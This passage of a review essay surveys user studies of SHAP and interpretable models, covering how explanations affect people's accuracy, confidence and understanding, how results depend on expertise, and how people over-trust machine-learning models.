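The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the features of the person or payment. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with a short explanation in words. They then decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The screen looked the same for every version of SHAP.

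The results are *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference. The baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity. For example, if 40% of people would feel strongly confident without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 means that 51% would with one. Figures in bold differ significantly from 1, judging from the printed standard errors.

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
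|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | **0.57** | 1.20 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.17 | **1.49** |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | **0.79** | 1.02 |
| From all cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| From all cases, one feature at a time (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | **1.52** | 1.20 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | **1.58** |
| From altered cases with a chosen output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.25 | **1.55** |
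| From cases with outputs in a chosen range (filtered) | 0.79 | **0.68** | **1.30** |

No version significantly changed accuracy, and the eight estimates average out to almost no effect, but the margins of error are wide. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with the joint-marginal version could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%. For marginal SHAP, the version most people use, the range is about 55% to 72%, so any benefit is probably small.

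Several versions made people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their results show unjustified confidence, but they don't show that explanations led people to accept more of the model's mistakes. People were much more likely to be wrong on cases the model got wrong, perhaps because they followed it or perhaps because those cases were hard for everyone.

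The confidence is more worrying because of how the researchers calculated the SHAP values. They trained neural networks to estimate the values so that all versions would be equally fast. For six versions, the most important feature according to the networks matched that of a slower reference calculation at least 80% of the time. The figure was 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. These two versions raised confidence the most, even though their diagrams often put the wrong feature first.

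Researchers often judge explanations by formal scores instead of testing them with people. One score measures how quickly a model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed, and another measures how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few features. None of the scores that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The filtered version had the most concentrated explanations and the best result on a related test that adds features back, yet people found it confusing. A company that chose explanations by these scores could easily pick one that its staff dislike.

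The study could also have compared interpretable models with black boxes, because some predictions came from logistic regression and others from boosted trees (LightGBM). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues accounted for model type in their analysis but did not report its effect in the main results or the appendix. Other researchers could estimate it from the published reviews. That comparison would still be limited, because participants saw SHAP bars for both models and never saw the logistic regression's formula.

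### Working with an interpretable model that is often wrong

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) showed people an interpretable model, an EBM with readable curves, that predicted hourly bike rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one that showed demand rising in strong winds.

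The 42 participants practiced on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. Some could ask a chatbot about the model, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. All the participants then made predictions for new cases without feedback, the chatbot or the list.

Participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, so they corrected some of its mistakes. It is unclear how much the curves helped, because everyone saw them. People might have done as well without them, using feedback and common sense about cycling. Participants correctly answered about half of the questions on how the model worked and a third of those on where it went wrong. Guessing would have scored 20% and 17%, respectively.

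Participants' average error was 101 rentals with the chatbot and 98 with the fixed answers, which is not a significant difference. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but their figures are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 10 rentals for the chatbot to one of about 15 for the fixed answers. That range is wide, given that participants' lead over the model was only 21 rentals. Many participants also made little use of the help available.

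### The average over many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about choices between fixed options. People given an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants). On average, they did slightly better than people who saw only the prediction (7,706 participants).

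Comparing people who get a prediction and an explanation with people who get no help reveals little about the explanation, because most of the benefit may come from the prediction. In the meal experiment, the AI's answer raised accuracy by 22 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another six. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an influential test of SHAP for this reason. In that test, five anesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but none of them used the predictions without the explanations.

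Even the small average gain may be an overestimate, since Haag found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the result. This fits the theory Haag uses, that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. If that is right, no type of explanation would be best in general, and an average over many tasks would hide both successes and failures.

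Most experiments also give people little time to learn from the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to a review of 74 studies of people and AI working on the same tasks, calls for experiments that test learning and feedback directly. Such experiments might matter because the bike-rental participants beat their model after practicing with feedback.

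### Where explanations have helped

Some studies have found large benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts in a manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower with an explained AI than with a black box. The researchers had expected explanations to help experts check the AI's predictions against their own knowledge, and so overrule it when it was wrong.

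*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) found that people made better judgments when they could compare several explanations. Thirty machine-learning students and practitioners judged whether a model's predictions of kidney injury for 12 patients were right. Half of the predictions were wrong.

Participants first saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. They then saw a what-if chart showing how the prediction would change if the most important feature changed. Finally, they saw SHAP values and a what-if chart for another feature. The share of correct answers rose from 52% to 66%.

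Part of this gain came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which counted as wrong and fell from 13% to 5% of the total. Among people who gave a definite answer, accuracy also rose, from about 60% to 69%. The study had no comparison group that only had more time to think, and Baniecki and colleagues had picked the patients for whom three experts agreed most about what the explanations showed. The result therefore suggests what several clear explanations can achieve together, not what people should expect for a typical patient.

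In many of these successes, the explanation gives people a way to check the answer. In one meal photo, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The similar photos all showed the wrong food, so anyone who compared them with the meal could see the mistake. A person who knows that few people cycle in strong winds can likewise spot the fault in the bike model's curve and adjust the prediction.

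A SHAP diagram for a payment is harder to use this way. It may show that a new email address raised the risk score, and the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but many honest customers have new addresses. The students in Weerts and colleagues' study often compared SHAP values with common sense. One group noticed that investment profits had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which seemed backwards. This gave them good reason to doubt how the model had reached its prediction, but it didn't show what the person earned.

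Alufaisan and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations may improve decisions only when the data is very intuitive. But intuitive data can't be enough on its own, because people could have checked the ingredient lists too. In one list, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocado and bacon. Yet people caught fewer mistakes with the lists than with the photos, perhaps because comparing pictures takes less effort than reading a list and working out how much fat each item contains.

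## How results depend on who is asked

An analyst needs three separate skills to use a SHAP diagram of a suspicious payment: knowledge of fraud, enough training in machine learning to know what a SHAP value is, and practice reading charts. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, point out that very few studies consider how expertise changes people's understanding of an explanation. The groups that researchers do compare, such as doctors and laypeople, often differ in more than one of these skills.

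### Data scientists with an additive model or SHAP

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied people who work with machine learning. The researchers first watched 11 employees of a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model from the same software package as the EBM, with one readable curve per feature. The other five had SHAP plots of LightGBM, a black box. The two models were almost equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

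The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 people questioned this. Only one noticed that three of the job categories were different names for federal employees. Yet on average, people rated their confidence in understanding the charts 5.6 out of 7. One person who saw the jump in the additive model's curve wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several people trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One SHAP user said they didn't fully understand the values but assumed the tool displayed them for a good reason.

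Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, again assigning each person one of the two tools at random. About half saw displays in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who used the additive model, an EBM, read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP plots, felt more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort. This is better evidence for interpretable models than most experiments provide, because the EBM's accuracy is competitive with that of black boxes. But the questions tested whether people could read a chart, for example to find the third most important feature, not whether they could predict the model's output. The two tools also draw different charts, so better-designed SHAP plots might have removed the difference.

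The scrambled displays made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and those with the additive model became more skeptical than those with SHAP. But few people mentioned any suspicion, and the groups' ratings of whether the model was ready for use did not differ significantly. Overall, about two-thirds rated it as ready. So Kaur and colleagues found over-trust with both kinds of model, even though one was easier to read.

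Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately and rated the model as less ready for use. More experienced people were also less confident in the explanations, but the correlation was only −0.17, so experience accounts for about 3% of the variation. Kaur and colleagues nevertheless describe this link as strong. One person with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in a scrambled display.

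Nobody assigned experience at random in these comparisons, so experienced people may have read the charts better for some other reason. The comparison between confused and unconfused teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey has the same weakness.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a smaller study with a similar pattern. It involved 36 people with different backgrounds and a system that builds models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process.

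### Lawyers, doctors and engineers

Experts in a subject can still find SHAP values meaningless. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts reviewed explanations of recommended settings for an industrial process. They skipped the breakdown of feature contributions and looked for the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on what the values meant. The researchers then removed the raw SHAP values, put the recommendation first and rounded the numbers, changing a pressure of 166.8 bar to 165, for example.

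The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* had similar trouble. Nine of them completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal consultant, and the researchers also held six interviews. The experts judged several explanations of a random forest's decision to refuse a customer a loan. Eight saw local SHAP diagrams, and their opinions ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Two thought the diagrams could mislead people. The experts found the global SHAP ranking even less helpful, partly because it contained nothing about the customer's case.

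Because of their training, the experts judged an explanation by whether a customer could use it to check that the decision was lawful and to contest it. Most thought local SHAP inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness, but they were evenly split on whether it would help a customer contest the decision. One said the diagram at least shows customers where to inquire further, even if they don't understand it. A data scientist looking for faults in a model might be satisfied with a diagram that gives a lawyer no grounds for an objection. The study used nine hand-picked experts and didn't test what they had understood, so it cannot show how common these views are or whether the experts read the diagrams correctly.

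*ContextualSHAP* (2025) asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate the same three explanations: a SHAP diagram alone, the diagram with a general text, and the diagram with a text written for the reader's situation. When asked how confident they were that they had understood the model's reasoning, the laypeople gave average ratings of 1.6, 3.0 and 3.8 out of 5. The doctors gave 3, 4 and 4. The study attributes the doctors' higher ratings for the diagram alone to their medical knowledge. That is possible, but two doctors are too few to establish it, and doctors may also have more practice with charts and statistics.

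Ford and Keane isolated subject knowledge better by varying the material instead of the people. A neural network classified handwritten digits, and participants saw similar examples as explanations. Some digits were the familiar 0 to 9, while others were in Kannada, a script from southern India that the participants did not know. Among the 96 participants, familiarity strongly affected how long people took and how correct and helpful they judged the system to be. Subject knowledge therefore changes how people react to an explanation, though speed and ratings do not directly measure understanding.

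### Reading the charts

Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could not say what the charts measured, even with a tutorial. For charts explaining a single prediction, about 6% described the score axis accurately and another 16% described it partly. More than half did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers. Training in machine learning evidently does not ensure that people can read these charts.

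The charts may be part of the problem. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, point out that SHAP's own plots show more than a plain bar chart, such as how the contributions add up, which may make them less simple. One of the legal experts preferred written text to any plot.

None of these studies measured skill with charts separately from the other two kinds of expertise. A short test with ordinary charts beforehand would show whether the people who misread SHAP plots have trouble with charts in general or don't understand what a SHAP value is.

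### Guessing the output from what one already believes

Because people can do well at forward simulation by guessing the truth, it is hard to compare experts with laypeople. Suppose a forest is right about 87% of pupils, as Bell and colleagues' was, and a teacher who has never seen it is right about 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.72

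The teacher would score 72% on forward simulation. Someone who is right about only 60% of pupils would score 57%. Neither of them knows anything about the model, yet the 15-point gap looks like a difference in how well they understand it.

On a test balanced like Hase and Bansal's, both people would score 50%, because the teacher's knowledge helps on the cases the model gets right and hurts equally on those it gets wrong. This holds only if the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If teachers also tend to misjudge the pupils the model gets wrong, a teacher might be right about 85% of the pupils the model gets right and only 50% of the others. Even on a balanced test, the teacher would then match the model's output 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 67.5% of the time. A control group without explanations therefore has to consist of the same kind of people as the group that receives them.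 In *Transferable XAI* (2026), participants without explanations relied on prior knowledge and guesswork to work out how a model's behavior in one domain related to its behavior in another.

Made-up topics, such as the food preferences of aliens, avoid this problem, but they also remove the knowledge that a doctor or teacher would use to check an explanation. Experiments that use them can show whether people are able to follow a rule, but not whether a doctor would notice that a rule is medically absurd.

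Prior beliefs can also help people justify whatever a chart shows. One data scientist who used SHAP thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, who saw a scrambled display, told a similar story about education, marriage and race and concluded that the display made sense.

### How well people think they understand

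In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether SHAP gives people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use what they know.

Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests in a table, with a random forest's estimate of the risk that each borrower would not repay. Red and blue shading showed the SHAP value of each feature. Participants could also load other requests or enter an imaginary one to see the model's prediction. They then wrote how they thought the model worked, predicted its output for new cases, and saw how many they got right.

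After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of particular values and how features interact. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Only the online group first saw the predictions without SHAP.

| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Online |
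|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without SHAP | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In both groups, seeing the test results lowered people's ratings, but taking the test did not. On average, participants got 2.85 of eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent more time on it.

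People clearly rated their understanding too high before they saw their results, but SHAP may not have been the main cause. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any SHAP values, and the rating rose by only 0.42 points afterward. Chromik and colleagues did not test a group without SHAP, so the study cannot show whether SHAP made people more overconfident or whether it improved their predictions.

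Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the false impression forms. They paid most attention to unusual cases and to effects that contradicted their beliefs, such as the belief that borrowers with fewer dependents are safer. Some then remembered a simple rule, for instance that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another feature that had mattered. They could explain single loans but did not know how far to generalize from them.

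Many studies, including the one with medical students, collect only ratings, and most researchers write their own rating questions without checking what the questions measure. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) took more care in developing a scale for how predictable a system seems. They started with 60 statements and kept six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average rating.

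The scale covers two reasons why a system may be hard to predict. People may have seen too few of its outputs, or the outputs may be partly random. In a first study, 200 people rated made-up systems that sorted colored shapes into classes A and B. They gave clearly different scores to systems that differed in these two ways, so the scale responds to predictability when people have no beliefs about the right answer.

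A second study, also with 200 people, used restaurant reviews. The model was interpretable. It added up a positive or negative score for each word and predicted the sign of the total. Participants saw 20 examples, half of which the model got wrong, and then predicted the model's output for new sentences. Some saw the importance of each word as shading on the text or as a bar chart, and some could also try out their own sentences.

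Shading made the system seem more predictable than bars did, although both displays contained the same information. But neither display significantly improved people's predictions, even though the explanations were exact. In other groups, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores. This made people's predictions much worse, but the system did not seem significantly less predictable to them. Each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the system.

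Scores on the scale had almost no correlation with correct predictions (0.05). Schuff and colleagues report that the scale does predict correctness, but only in an analysis that also adjusts for trust and for a similar questionnaire whose scores correlate strongly with the new scale's. A developer could not tell from the ratings alone who understands a system.

Among the data scientists, by contrast, confidence in understanding the charts correlated with reading them correctly, at 0.49. Perhaps people can judge fairly well whether they have found a value on a chart, but not whether they can predict a model's output. This would fit Hase and Bansal's finding that ratings did not predict accuracy, and the finding that some versions of SHAP made fraud analysts and other reviewers more confident but not more accurate.

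A feeling of understanding does not always lead to trust. The lay participants in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reported that they understood the explanations well, but interpretability did not significantly increase their trust. In Schuff and colleagues' study, people found the system more predictable when its explanations used shading instead of bars, but they trusted it less.

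### Choosing features that readers understand

A small decision tree is of little use to someone who does not know what its first test measures. Bell and colleagues removed zip codes partly for this reason. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) made choosing understandable features a regular step in building a model.

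The researchers asked members of the public to rate how understandable each feature was in two datasets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on physical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they trained two random forests with five features each. One forest used the five most informative features, while the other used the five most understandable features from a longer list of informative ones and was only slightly less accurate. A simple program turned each forest's SHAP values into sentences that stated the prediction, the features that supported it and any that counted against it.

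People who rated the explanations one at a time gave slightly higher scores to those with understandable features, but the difference was not significant. When people saw two explanations side by side, they preferred the ones with understandable features significantly more often than chance. The advantage may be too small to notice without a direct comparison. Rossberg and colleagues measured ratings and preferences, so it remains unknown whether such features help people predict a model's output. The method would work just as well for a tree or a formula. A tree might benefit more from understandable features than a forest, because people read a tree's tests directly.

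### Who is missing

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or people trained in machine learning. Even the "lay" groups were often well educated. Chromik and colleagues, for example, required their online participants to have a university degree. Studies that included professionals usually had very few of them, such as two doctors, three fraud analysts or nine legal experts. Bell and colleagues' survey of teachers is an exception.

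Almost no experiments study the people whom models are used to judge. Researchers ask volunteers to imagine being a lender or a bank's consultant, but rarely test whether people who were actually refused a loan can understand why. Such people have more reason to study an explanation closely, and perhaps more reason to doubt it. There is also little evidence about people with weak reading or number skills, or about those who have used the same model for months.

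No experiment described here directly tests whether the best kind of model depends on the kind of user. Bell and colleagues surveyed people in two occupations, but each group saw different data. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compares ten novices with ten experts, but all of them use post-hoc explanations, and the study measures usability and satisfaction. Kaur and colleagues came closest. They randomly assigned people with different amounts of experience to use either an additive model or SHAP, but did not report whether the additive model's advantage was larger for beginners. Their survey data could be used to get a first answer.

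A proper test would give two groups, such as doctors and laypeople, the same cases and randomly assign each person an interpretable model or an explained black box. It would need many people because it has to measure the difference between the models in each group and then compare the two differences. If each person answered one question, about 700 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the models (60% against 70% correct). Detecting that this difference is 10 points larger for laypeople than for doctors would take about 2,800 people, half of them doctors. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.
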